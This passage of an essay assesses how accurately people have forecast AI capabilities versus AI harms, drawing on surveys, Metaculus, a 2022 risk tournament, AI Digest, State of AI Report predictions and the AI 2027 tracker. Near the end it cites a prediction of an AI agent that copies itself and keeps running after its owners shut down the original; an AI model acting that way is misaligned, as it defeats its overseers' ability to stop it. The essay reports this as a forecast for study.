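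This considerably weakens the 2016 result, because a group that understood the pace of AI should have become more accurate as the events approached. The good score in 2023 may be partly due to the survey's lucky timing.

### The record of Metaculus

Users of the forecasting website Metaculus choose their own questions and can see their past scores, so they might do better. In 2023, Metaculus analyzed all its resolved AI questions, which covered funding, laws and company strategy as well as capabilities.

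| Questions | Community forecast | Metaculus's weighted forecast | Uninformed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 yes-or-no questions | 0.207 | 0.182 | 0.25 |
| 88 numerical questions | 0.096 | 0.103 | 0.172 |

The weighted forecast gives more weight to users with better records. For yes-or-no questions, the table shows Brier scores, and the baseline always forecasts 50%. For numerical questions, such as what a test score will be, a forecast gives the probability that the result will fall below each possible value. Its score is the average of the Brier scores for those probabilities, and the baseline spreads the probability evenly over the permitted range.

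An earlier analysis of a smaller set of questions found a score of 0.237 and called the performance "near chance". Metaculus's analysts disagreed, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can't do much better than 0.207 on uncertain questions. Such a forecaster, giving an event a probability p, can expect a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.21 at 30% or 70% and 0.25 at 50%. The analysts also ran a simulation in which the community's probabilities were exactly right, and the community still scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

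Their argument shows that the score is consistent with good calibration, but always answering 50% is a weak baseline, and someone who always stated the base rate might have scored about as well. The result for numerical questions is stronger, because the community's score was 44% below the baseline, compared with 17% for the yes-or-no questions. But the baseline there was an even spread, which someone who assumed that next year's figure would resemble this year's would probably beat too.

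Metaculus forecasts improved on a simple formula based on past frequencies, but by less on AI than on other subjects. Alexander cites figures from the forecaster Vasco Grilo, who measured an improvement of 0.88 on 56 AI questions and 1.25 on all 1,373 yes-or-no questions. Either AI is harder to forecast than other subjects, or these particular AI questions were harder than most.

### Self-driving cars

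Self-driving cars are the clearest exception to the pattern of AI capabilities arriving earlier than forecast. In August 2016, Ford announced that it would have a fully autonomous car in commercial ride-hailing service by 2021. A month later, Lyft's president, John Zimmer, wrote that autonomous cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years. In October 2016, Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in April 2019 he said more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020.

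None of this happened on time. The company Ford financed to develop the technology closed in 2022. Tesla opened a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat. Autonomous cars still don't provide most Lyft rides, so Zimmer's forecast was at least five years too early.

Yet a more modest prediction, that some company would sell driverless rides by 2021, would have been right. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened such a service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. By the spring of 2025 it was selling more than 250,000 rides a week. In 2026 driverless taxis carry paying passengers in a number of American and Chinese cities, but only in areas their operators have chosen. The executives mistakenly treated a car that could drive itself in one suburb as nearly able to drive itself anywhere. A car has to handle whatever happens on the road,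 and a failure can kill someone, whereas a program in a contest such as the Putnam faces 12 problems and loses 10 points for each one it fails.

The surveyed researchers were more careful. In 2016 they gave an even chance that machines could drive trucks better and more cheaply than people by 2027, six years after the dates that Ford and Lyft had set for driverless taxis. The 2022 and 2023 surveys both produced later dates for truck driving, according to Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. 2027 is still a year away, but driverless trucks so far do only a small part of trucking.

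### What the errors depended on

The accuracy of forecasts depended most on the kind of task. Forecasts for language, code and mathematics were usually too late, by two or three years for tasks that researchers thought were close and by decades for competition mathematics. Forecasts for games, household robots and cars were more often too early. A plausible reason is that developers can train a model on huge amounts of text and check its answers easily, whereas a robot has to practice in the physical world. But the running robots show that physical skills can also improve abruptly.

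*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reviewed the forecasts that Open Philanthropy had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. It found that forecasters underestimated progress on standard AI tests but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of new research papers. These errors canceled out, so the forecasts as a whole showed no bias.

The effect of a forecast's horizon on its accuracy is harder to measure. Prieto found no sign that forecasts about two years ahead were less accurate than those less than a year ahead. Among the 2016 milestones, the distant forecasts have missed by the most, but a milestone forecast for 2050 can only have been settled by now if it came early. That selection doesn't fully explain the errors, because the respondents who named years gave both the Putnam and the theorem milestones a chance of 10% or less by mid-2026,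 and AI has reached one and much of the other.

Company executives did worst on driving, where they had products to sell and investors to persuade. Among researchers, the date they gave for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people was related to the region where they had studied, but not to their seniority or number of citations. Those who had been undergraduates in Asia expected an even chance within 30 years, and those who had been undergraduates in North America within 74, so at least one group's date will be wrong by 22 years or more.

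Forecasts of AI at this general level also change suddenly. The surveys' even-chance date was 2061 in 2016, 2060 in 2022, and 2047 in 2023, after ChatGPT. Respondents to the 2016 survey expected the automation of all occupations some 77 years later than the automation of all tasks, though the two sound nearly the same. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that nobody has a track record of forecasting AI at this level, so good results on narrow milestones are only indirect evidence of how well anyone can do it.

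Forecasters who have learned to expect fast progress can overestimate it. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted that by the middle of that year the best model would fix 85% of the software bugs in a standard test, up from 72%. The actual figure was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Other forecasts were too slow. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in May 2026 an Anthropic model reached the range that experts and skilled forecasters had predicted for December on a measure of how long a task AI can complete reliably. Adjusting every forecast in the same direction, for example by halving the estimated time left, would have made some of these forecasts more accurate and others less accurate.

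## Do harm forecasts err differently from capability forecasts?

The researchers who answered the 2016 survey expected AI to master language, code and mathematics later than it did, whereas many of the harms predicted in the same years came late or not at all. This difference could come from who made the forecasts, rather than from a general tendency to underestimate what AI can do and overestimate the damage. Campaigners, politicians and executives made most of the harm predictions, while the survey respondents were answering a questionnaire and had no cause to promote.

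A fairer comparison would use forecasts of harms and capabilities made by the same people, or judged by the same graders. Four records come close: a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, a survey about the year 2025, an investment firm's annual predictions, and a volunteer's tracker of the *AI 2027* scenario. All four contain fewer forecasts of actual harm than one might expect.

### The tournament of 2022

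The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that it had 169 participants, of whom 80 were experts and 89 were superforecasters, people with outstanding results in earlier forecasting contests. They made individual forecasts, then joined teams and tried to change each other's minds. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on those.

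Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability that each gave to the result AI went on to achieve.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

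The same improvements in language models produced all four results, so this is closer to one large mistake than to four. Had the results been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have put the chance of all four happening at about three in 100,000. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes others making the same mistake in an earlier experiment, from 2021 to 2023, in which experts and superforecasters both expected much lower scores on tests such as MATH than models achieved.

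The tournament can't show whether the same people overestimated harm from AI, because the AI questions with known answers were all about progress. The nearest comparison is a question about the chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median answers of 1.5% for superforecasters and 3.3% for specialists in existential risk. No such attack took place, so the Brier scores are about 0.0002 and 0.001. Both are excellent, but a forecast of 0% would have scored better.

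The questions about AI disasters have deadlines in 2030 or later. Hadshar reports that superforecasters gave a 0.01% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, and AI experts gave 0.35%. For 2100, the figures were 2.13% and 12%. If 2030 passes without such a catastrophe, we will learn little about which group was right, because both probabilities were so small.

Short-run accuracy did not help settle the disagreement about long-run risk. The institute compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions over three years with their estimates of risk by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. Superforecasters and experts were also about equally accurate on short-run questions, and individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend.

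In the tournament, the participants who underestimated AI test scores also overestimated how fast green technology would spread. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Unlike a test score, the spread of green technology depends on companies financing, building and running equipment. Harm also depends on people putting a technology to use, so the errors in harm forecasts might have a similar cause.

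### AI Digest's survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the publication AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Most had worked or studied in AI for only a few years. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. If pessimists about AI exaggerate near-term harm, this group should have done so.

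About half of the survey covered scores on AI tests. The rest covered what Epoch AI, which analyzed the results with the organizers, called real-world impacts. The last column of the table shows the median respondent's expected rise as a percentage of the actual rise, so a figure below 100% means the median forecast was too low.

| Question | Start | Forecast | Outcome | Expected rise as a share of actual rise |
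|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |
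| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | About 660% |

The forecasts of test scores were clearly better than the other two, though luck may have helped. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that o3 scored 24% on FrontierMath, so the median forecast from people who answered before the announcement was already out of date when 2025 began. Later answers raised the final median to almost exactly the right figure.

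The two worst errors were in opposite directions, with respondents expecting too little revenue and too much public concern. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. So the survey doesn't support a general rule that AI's effects on the world arrive more slowly than forecasters expect.

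Neither revenue nor public concern is a harm. The closest the survey came to harm was a set of four questions about OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were:

| Would OpenAI raise its rating? | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, from low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, from medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Acting autonomously, from low to medium | 65% | Yes |
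| Persuasion, from medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |

The median forecast has a Brier score of 0.26 on the three questions with an answer, slightly worse than always answering 50%. Most of the error comes from the question about biological and similar threats. OpenAI's rating would rise if a model invented an entirely new kind of weapon or gave meaningful help to someone with basic training. Many respondents reasoned, probably correctly, that models would not invent such weapons, but respondents underestimated how soon models would give that help.

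This group of worried forecasters therefore underestimated the danger, at least as OpenAI measured it. But a higher rating means only that a model could help someone build a weapon, whether or not anyone has. All four questions were about capability, the first of the three links in a harm prediction (capability, use and damage).

### Sixty-nine graded predictions

Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, has ended every edition of its *State of AI Report* since 2018 with predictions for the next twelve months. It grades its own predictions a year later. By the 2026 edition it had graded 69, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

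The firm labels each prediction by topic, but harm is not one of the topics. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* lists all 69 predictions with their grades, so they can be re-sorted by subject. In the table below, "capability" includes research results, "policy" covers governments, courts and geopolitics, and "business" covers investment, products and adoption.

| Subject | Hits | Partial | Misses | Score, counting partial hits as half |
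|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 13 | 3 | 5 | 69% |
| Harm | 0 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| Policy | 4 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| Business | 16 | 4 | 14 | 53% |

Many of the predictions could go in more than one row. Five of those under capability are about the size of a model, its training data, quantum hardware or the popularity of a method, and removing them raises the capability score to 72%. Five under business are about AI-made games, songs and apps or AI that runs on a phone, and moving them to capability lowers the capability score to 63%. Capability stays ahead either way, but its lead could easily be due to chance. Counting only full hits, the firm was right on 62% of capability predictions and 42% of the rest, and with samples this small, a gap of that size would often appear even if both kinds were equally hard to get right.

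The firm sometimes grades its own predictions generously. In 2021 it predicted that a small image-recognition model would match the best existing one with a tenth of the parameters. It counted the prediction as correct because of a model that scored 89.53%, against 90.88% for the best, and had about a fifth of the parameters.

The two harm predictions are a very poor sample, and neither came true as written. In 2023 the firm predicted that authorities would investigate an AI media company over misuse in the 2024 US election. It gave itself half credit, commenting "Not yet, but there's still time." In 2025 it predicted that an attack using deepfakes or AI agents would lead to the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the United Nations. The UN Security Council discussed AI risks in September 2026, but no attack is known to have prompted the discussion. Both predictions required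 an official response to the harm, so a serious attack could have happened without making either correct.

A reader who defines harm broadly might also count the prediction that opposition to data centers would sway the 2026 US elections, for a total of only three. That prediction got a partial grade because the report appeared before the vote.

The State of AI Report attributes its misses to "timing, more than direction". For example, it predicted in 2018 that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It graded this a miss a year later, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. The firm also says that it is better at predicting what engineers will do than what dealmakers and governments will do within twelve months. If so, forecasts about institutions are often too early, whether or not they concern harm.

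### The *AI 2027* tracker

An April 2026 post on the forum LessWrong reported the opposite of the usual pattern in *AI 2027 Tracker*, which follows 53 predictions from *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superhuman within a few years. The tracker's author wrote that most capability predictions were behind schedule, while those about safety, security and government were on time or early, and concluded that "risks are arriving before the raw capabilities that were supposed to produce them".

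The main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws by itself. The tracker's author counted this as about a year early, because *AI 2027* describes a comparable hacker in early 2027. But its section on late 2025 already describes a model whose training in coding also makes it a good hacker. Measured against that section, a model announced in April 2026 was roughly on time.

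The tracker's own totals are also hard to square with its claim about capabilities:

| Status in April 2026 | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

Three predictions were ahead of schedule and four were behind, too few to establish a difference between two kinds of prediction. AI agents gather the evidence and the author approves every change of status, so the results also depend on one person's judgment.

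FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* also found some of the same parallels between the scenario and events. Its forecasters, who had expected slower progress than the scenario described, were struck by the Mythos model and by the conflict between Anthropic and the US government. The government labeled the company a "supply chain risk" in February 2026 after it refused some of the Pentagon's terms, though a judge later blocked the designation. The forecasters admitted that a story is hard to score because nobody can say how many of its details were right.

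In February 2026 AI Futures Project also graded its own scenario and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. The tracker found a similar gap, but part of the gap may come from the grading. A predicted test score of 85% is wrong if the actual score is 74.5%, while many outcomes would fit a description of AI agents as "impressive in theory" but unreliable. Predictions about risk and politics tend to be descriptions of this kind.

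By the summer of 2026 the contrast had weakened. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put measurable progress at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. It conceded that the scenario's political story for mid-2026 was mostly wrong, since China had apparently not merged its AI projects into one national effort. It also judged that leading companies were not secure against top criminal hackers, contrary to the forecast for that date. The largest error was overestimating how much the public would worry about AI, a mistake that respondents to AI Digest's survey had also made.

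None of the tracker's best-known examples of early risks is a case of AI doing damage. Anthropic gave Mythos to about 40 organizations so that they could fix the flaws it found. The dispute with the Pentagon was a political conflict over AI. The tracker is therefore decent evidence that a dangerous capability arrived sooner than many people expected, but it provides little evidence about whether predictions of damage tend to be too early or too late.

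### Dangerous capabilities and damage

Much of the apparent conflict between these records disappears if we separate dangerous capabilities from the damage people do with them. Recent forecasts of dangerous capabilities have mostly been too low, like recent forecasts of other capabilities. Respondents to AI Digest's survey underestimated hacking scores and help with biological weapons. In a study by Forecasting Research Institute (2025), most experts said AI would not cross one important threshold for biological risk until 2030, but it had already done so in early 2025. The participants thought recent capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely, but no such epidemic is known to have followed.

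Forecasts of use and damage have more often been too high. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, wrote a scenario in 2021 in which AI propaganda played a large part. He has since acknowledged, in a remark quoted by Second Thoughts, that such propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared".

The pattern has exceptions, particularly among older forecasts. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence," a 2018 report by specialists, predicted that AI would automate hacking by 2023, but it couldn't do so reliably until later. Forecasters who thought driverless trucks would soon put drivers out of work also expected the capability itself too early. Whether people expect a dangerous capability too early or too late seems to depend on the task and the year, as with any other capability.

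### Delay after the capability arrives

The simplest explanation for forecasts that predict harm too early is that forecasters leave out the time it takes for people to adopt a technology and for the damage to follow. For example, a hypothetical forecaster in 2018 might have expected convincing deepfakes in 2021 and thought they would disrupt an election that same year. If the software was ready in 2019 but campaigns took another five years to adopt it, the disruption would have come in 2024. The forecaster would have predicted the capability two years too late and, by ignoring the adoption delay, the harm three years too early.

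This explains how one person can underestimate AI and overestimate its harm. It also implies that better capability forecasts would sometimes make harm forecasts worse. If our forecaster had correctly predicted that the software would arrive in 2019 but still allowed no time for adoption, the harm forecast would have been five years too early.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who also examined the 78 election cases from 2024, distinguish inventing a method from building products on it, and both from the slower process by which people and organizations change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to rearrange whole buildings around the new motors. Kapoor and Narayanan expect the pace of human change to limit the spread of AI in a similar way, however well it scores on tests, especially where mistakes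 are dangerous. Their essay appeared in the same month as *AI 2027* and is often treated as its opposite, though AI Futures Project published a piece that November on the common ground between the two.

Some evidence supports them. The tournament's participants made the same kind of error about carbon capture, which has nothing to do with AI. Second Thoughts also points out that the 65% figure for *AI 2027* mostly reflects test scores and data centers. Progress was only 17% of what the scenario predicted for how much AI would speed up AI research, which depends on people getting useful work out of the models.

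Revenue is evidence against Kapoor and Narayanan's theory. The three companies' annualized revenue rose to almost twice what a very optimistic group had forecast, and customers seldom pay for a product they haven't adopted. Kapoor and Narayanan could reasonably answer that buying access to a chatbot is only the beginning of adoption, and that reorganizing a hospital or a factory takes much longer. But that answer also means revenue isn't strong evidence for or against their theory.

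A more serious problem is that their reasons for slow adoption apply mainly to law-abiding organizations. A bank has to satisfy its regulators, train its staff and connect new software to old systems. A fraudster who clones a voice has none of these obligations and can tolerate a tool that fails nine times in ten. Some harmful uses, such as making sexualized images with Grok, have spread almost immediately. Slow adoption probably explains the absence of the predicted job losses, which require employers to reorganize work, better than it explains the slow arrival of AI-enabled crime.

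### Late or never?

People who gave the early warnings can reply that the harms came late, and that a late harm still vindicates the warning in what matters most. Four of the eight scenarios from the 2018 report missed the 2023 deadline but had come true by December 2026. Deepfakes reached American campaign advertising on a large scale six years after the election Adam Schiff had named. A policymaker who dismissed those warnings in 2021 because nothing had happened would have been unprepared for them.

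The reply that these harms are coming "late rather than never" is strong for phishing and automated hacking, where the harm clearly grew as the tools improved. It is weaker for radiologists, whose numbers rose while the tools improved, and it doesn't apply to drone massacres, which have no documented case. It also can't be proved wrong unless it sets a deadline, because a harm that hasn't come by 2026 may still come by 2030 or 2040.

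Predicting a harm too early also causes problems, even if the harm eventually occurs. A government that buys deepfake detection equipment in 2020 may have to replace it by 2026, and people who have heard five years of unfulfilled warnings may have stopped listening.

### Cheaper ways to do the same harm

Adoption takes time when people want a technology but can't use it yet. But attackers may not want the technology. In 2020, for example, propagandists preferred ordinary editing to deepfakes. The tournament's participants made the same point about biological weapons. One forecaster quoted by Williams said there were "so many other ways to kill people" that were easier to aim.

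If adoption is slow simply because attackers need time to learn, every feasible harm should eventually arrive. If attackers choose the cheapest method, a harm should arrive when AI becomes cheaper or more effective than the alternative, which may never happen for some harms. Spam fits the second explanation, because writing it by machine became nearly free after 2022 and AI-written spam then became common. Autonomous drones fit it too, since armies are most interested in them where jamming makes piloted drones unreliable.

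Cost is less useful for explaining harms when attackers are not trying to be efficient. People who make sexual deepfakes of a classmate or colleague want an image of that particular person. Before 2017, making one took skill with editing software, which few of them had. With deepfake tools, people who would not otherwise have acted became attackers, and forecasters who thought only about professional criminals and governments were likely to miss them.

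The idea that attackers had cheaper methods can also explain too much, since it can be applied after the fact to any harm that didn't occur. To test it, someone would have to estimate the costs in advance and predict the point at which attackers would switch to AI. None of the four records contains such a forecast.

### Harm is harder to measure

A test such as FrontierMath produces a score within hours of a new model's release. Evidence of harm, such as complaints, court cases and news stories, reaches the public slowly and seldom shows whether AI made a difference. Epoch AI suggests that respondents to AI Digest's survey did worse on real-world impacts partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from.

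The survey's results cast doubt on this. Respondents saw recent figures for revenue and public concern, just as they did for test scores, yet their forecasts were least accurate on those two questions. The revenue figure was a few months old, but Epoch AI calculates that the forecast would still have been far too low with an up-to-date one. On public concern, repeating the latest figure would have been much more accurate than the median forecast.

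Poor measurement also can't explain by itself why harm forecasts should be too high. Missing data would make them less accurate in both directions. But it would also make harms that have already happened look late or absent, because a grader needs evidence before marking a prediction as true. For example, a fraud that nobody recognizes as AI-enabled won't be counted as an AI harm. Some of the apparent difference in error between harm and capability forecasts may therefore come from missing records.

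Vague evidence affects the forecasts as well as the grades. People have little experience of very rare disasters on which to base their numbers, so the wording of a question can change their answers enormously. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) describes a 2023 survey in which respondents gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 when they answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Forecasts of next year's score on a mathematics test don't have a comparable problem, because last year's score is available and the answer must lie between 0% and 100%.

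### Incentives to warn and to sell

Campaigners need attention, and a harm five years away attracts more than one thirty years away. Companies need investors and customers, so they have reason to promise that capabilities will arrive soon. This would explain why car executives and opponents of autonomous weapons both predicted some developments too early, while academics answering an anonymous questionnaire in 2016 usually gave dates that were too late.

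The two motives can also occur together. A company that calls its own model dangerous is both warning the public and advertising the model's power. Critics made this complaint about OpenAI and GPT-2 in 2019. An observer can't tell from the statement alone which motive was stronger, and the danger may be real in either case.

Motives are hard to separate from beliefs. One team in the tournament noted that most research on nuclear winter, the cooling that might follow a nuclear war, seemed to come from people who had campaigned for arms control. The team could not tell whether campaigning had shaped the research or the research had led scientists to campaign. The same problem arises with AI, because people who sincerely expect a disaster are likely to study it and to speak out.

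It can also be sensible to warn of a harm without expecting it to happen. Suppose a harm would cost $100 million and could be fully prevented by spending $5 million on preparation. Preparing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above 5%. If someone warns at that threshold, about 19 out of 20 of the harms will fail to appear even if nobody prepares. The warnings will still have been good advice, but a grader who treats each one as a prediction would rate that person a terrible forecaster.

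In the few cases available, forecasters who were rewarded for accuracy and asked for a number did not exaggerate near-term harm. In Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023), 132 people gave a final forecast of 0.4% that a major cyberattack would make important use of language models before 2025, and the answer was no. They had also given only a 1% chance that a politician would blame a deepfake for a major defeat. This supports the idea that the errors come partly from who makes public predictions and which predictions people remember. But the Metaculus questions covered short periods and required extreme events, so low forecasts were easy to give.

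### What so few cases can show

The four records contain many forecasts of capability and almost none of damage. The State of AI Report's two harm predictions are too few to establish a success rate. If each had a 50% chance of being a full hit, both would fail a quarter of the time. The two Metaculus questions are also too few. Even if the true chance of each event had been 10%, far above the forecasts, there would have been about an 81% chance that neither happened. A study would need roughly 40 independent harm predictions and as many capability predictions to have a good chance of telling a 60% success rate from a 30% one.

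We can draw a narrower conclusion from the records with some confidence, which is that since about 2021 forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how well language models would do on tests, including tests of dangerous skills such as hacking. Several groups made this error independently, and the tournament's participants made it despite months of discussing their forecasts and an incentive to be accurate.

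The evidence that people overestimate harm is weaker. It comes mainly from individual predictions that different people made for different reasons from 2015 to 2020, and from cases where graders know that a capability existed but have poor evidence of how people used it. The best-supported explanation is a delay between capability and damage, because it fits the election deepfakes, the phishing and the slow change in employment. But the delay has ranged from weeks for sexual images to many years for campaign advertising, so adding a standard number of years to a harm forecast would not correct it.

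Newer forecasts will provide better evidence. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public who have forecast financial losses from cybercrime and smaller harmful events involving AI. Three of the State of AI Report's nine predictions for 2027 also concern harmful events: the theft of a leading model in an AI-led attack, an AI agent that copies itself and keeps running after its owners shut down the original, and an abnormal stock movement that a US regulator or exchange attributes to AI agents.

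## Did the warnings prevent the harms?

The best defense of a failed prediction of harm is that it was self-defeating, meaning that it led people to prevent the harm. Someone who grades only outcomes will mark such a prediction wrong, though it may have been more useful than any that came true.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the COVID-19 pandemic. Suppose a government orders social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a surge in cases is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the surge, and without it the surge always comes. Any forecast will then be wrong. A forecast of 90% leads to distancing and no surge, while a forecast of 40% leads to no distancing and a surge.

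The problem is milder when people respond gradually. The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that influential economic forecasts could never be right, because publishing them changed the economy. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), three scholars answered him in 1954 by showing that a correct forecast exists in principle if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. For example, suppose a harm has an 80% chance of occurring if the published forecast is 0%, and that chance falls by six percentage points for every ten points the forecast rises. A forecast of 50% lowers the chance by 30 points, to 50%, so the forecast is correct.

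Anyone who claims that a warning prevented a harm has to identify the action that prevented it. Campaigners against autonomous weapons never got a ban, and OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2 within nine months of its warning. The most complete case for prevention concerns deepfakes in the 2020 US election.

### Four possible reasons for a quiet election

Deepfakes played very little part in that election. Meneses argued in 2021 that the warnings had been exaggerated, but that the exaggeration helped to keep malicious deepfakes away. He identified four factors:

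- Social media companies intervened. In January 2020 Facebook said it would remove AI-made videos likely to mislead viewers about what someone had said, and Twitter announced a broader policy in February.
- California and Texas passed laws. From early 2020, California prohibited people from maliciously distributing deceptive video or audio of a candidate within 60 days of an election.
- The technology was hard to use, for the reasons Hwang had given.
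- The public knew more about disinformation than in 2016. Meneses thought this might be the least important factor.

Meneses also quoted Paul Barrett of New York University, who thought the warnings might have convinced would-be deepfake makers that others would quickly expose them. But Meneses agreed that any explanation was conjecture and doubted that the same combination would work in other elections.

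Each factor can be tested by checking whether it came before the election, whether anyone enforced it, and whether deepfakes were also absent where it was missing.

| Factor | In place before the election? | Enforced? | Did deepfakes stay away without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform rules | Yes | Little evidence | Yes, in 2018 |
| State laws | Yes, in two states | No case cited | Yes, in the other 48 states |
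| Difficult technology | Yes | Does not apply | No, they spread as it became easier |
| Public awareness | Yes | Does not apply | No clear test |

Deepfakes were also absent from the 2018 midterms, more than a year before the platforms had rules against them, which suggests that the rules were not what kept them away. Twitter reported labeling 300,000 tweets as misleading around the 2020 election but did not mention deepfakes. One of the few deepfakes that attracted attention, a video of Joe Biden sticking out his tongue, came from President Trump's Twitter account. Meneses thought it very likely that detection software had blocked others before anyone saw them. That is possible, but the companies were under heavy criticism over disinformation and had good reason to publicize such a success.

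The laws are no better an explanation for the rarity of deepfakes in 2020. Meneses did not list Arizona, Georgia or Wisconsin, which decided the election, among the states with a law. A federal law of December 2019 ordered a report on foreign deepfakes and created a prize for detecting them, but did not ban them. In October 2026 there was still no federal regulation of AI in political campaigns, as Dale Leal reported, so federal rules can't explain why deepfakes were rare in 2020 and common in 2026. James Talarico, a frequent target in 2026, was running in Texas, which had passed a law early. That law may not have applied to the advertisements targeting him, but it evidently did not deter their sponsors.

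The effect of awareness is harder to test because nobody can find a comparable electorate that had never heard of deepfakes. But awareness did not fully protect people, since the experimental deepfake of Elizabeth Warren deceived many viewers in the fall of 2020.

The remaining factor, the difficulty of the technology, has the best evidence because it is the only one whose disappearance coincided with a rise in deepfakes. By 2026, Republican campaigns were using AI to show opponents beside unpopular Democrats such as Hillary Clinton, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). Even after the party's heavy losses, Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns still had a lot to try. But the warnings did not make deepfakes hard to produce in 2020, and Meneses conceded that this factor was at least partly separate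 from the efforts at prevention. It therefore gives the least support of any factor to the idea that warnings prevented the harm.

### Simpler deceptions

The main rival explanation is that propagandists didn't need deepfakes. A month before the 2020 election, the digital forensics specialist Hany Farid compared a deepfake to a bazooka and selective editing to a slingshot. "And it turns out the slingshot works," he said in NPR's *Where Are The Deepfakes In This Presidential Election?* (2020). Matt Turek, who worked on detecting manipulated media at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, added that nobody could yet download an app, type in a script and get a convincing fake.

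Both explanations can be partly true. A propagandist who feared that Facebook would remove a deepfake had one more reason to use ordinary editing. But if ordinary editing already worked, most propagandists would probably have chosen it even without the new rules.

Sexual deepfakes help distinguish between the explanations. California passed a law against them alongside its election law, and both took effect in early 2020. Yet most deepfakes shared around that time were pornographic, and Farid called them "a huge problem". Warnings and a law did not prevent the harm in this case, where people had no easier substitute for the technology. The comparison isn't perfect, because the platforms' new rules were about misleading videos.

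The elections of 2024 fit the same explanation. Deepfakes had become much easier to make, but Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, concluded that traditional sources of influence had overshadowed AI. A defender of the warnings could reply that there had been even more of them by 2024, and that they had helped prevent the harm. The outcome can't settle this, because we would expect it under either explanation. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with prediction markets. If a market gives a candidate an 85% chance and the candidate loses, the market may have been wrong, or the high odds may have made supporters complacent.

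### The year 2000 bug

The Y2K problem, a better-documented case from outside AI, shows what kinds of evidence can help. Early programmers saved scarce storage by writing years with two digits, so many systems would have read 2000 as 1900. Rough estimates in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, a lecture by the software engineer Martyn Thomas (2017), put worldwide spending on the problem at $300 billion to $500 billion. When the date came, there were only minor disruptions.

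John Koskinen, who coordinated the US response to Y2K, was sure that the work had prevented a disaster. In *What Happened to Y2K?* (Office of International Information Programs, 2000), he said that without the previous two years of repairs, the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened and payroll systems would have failed.

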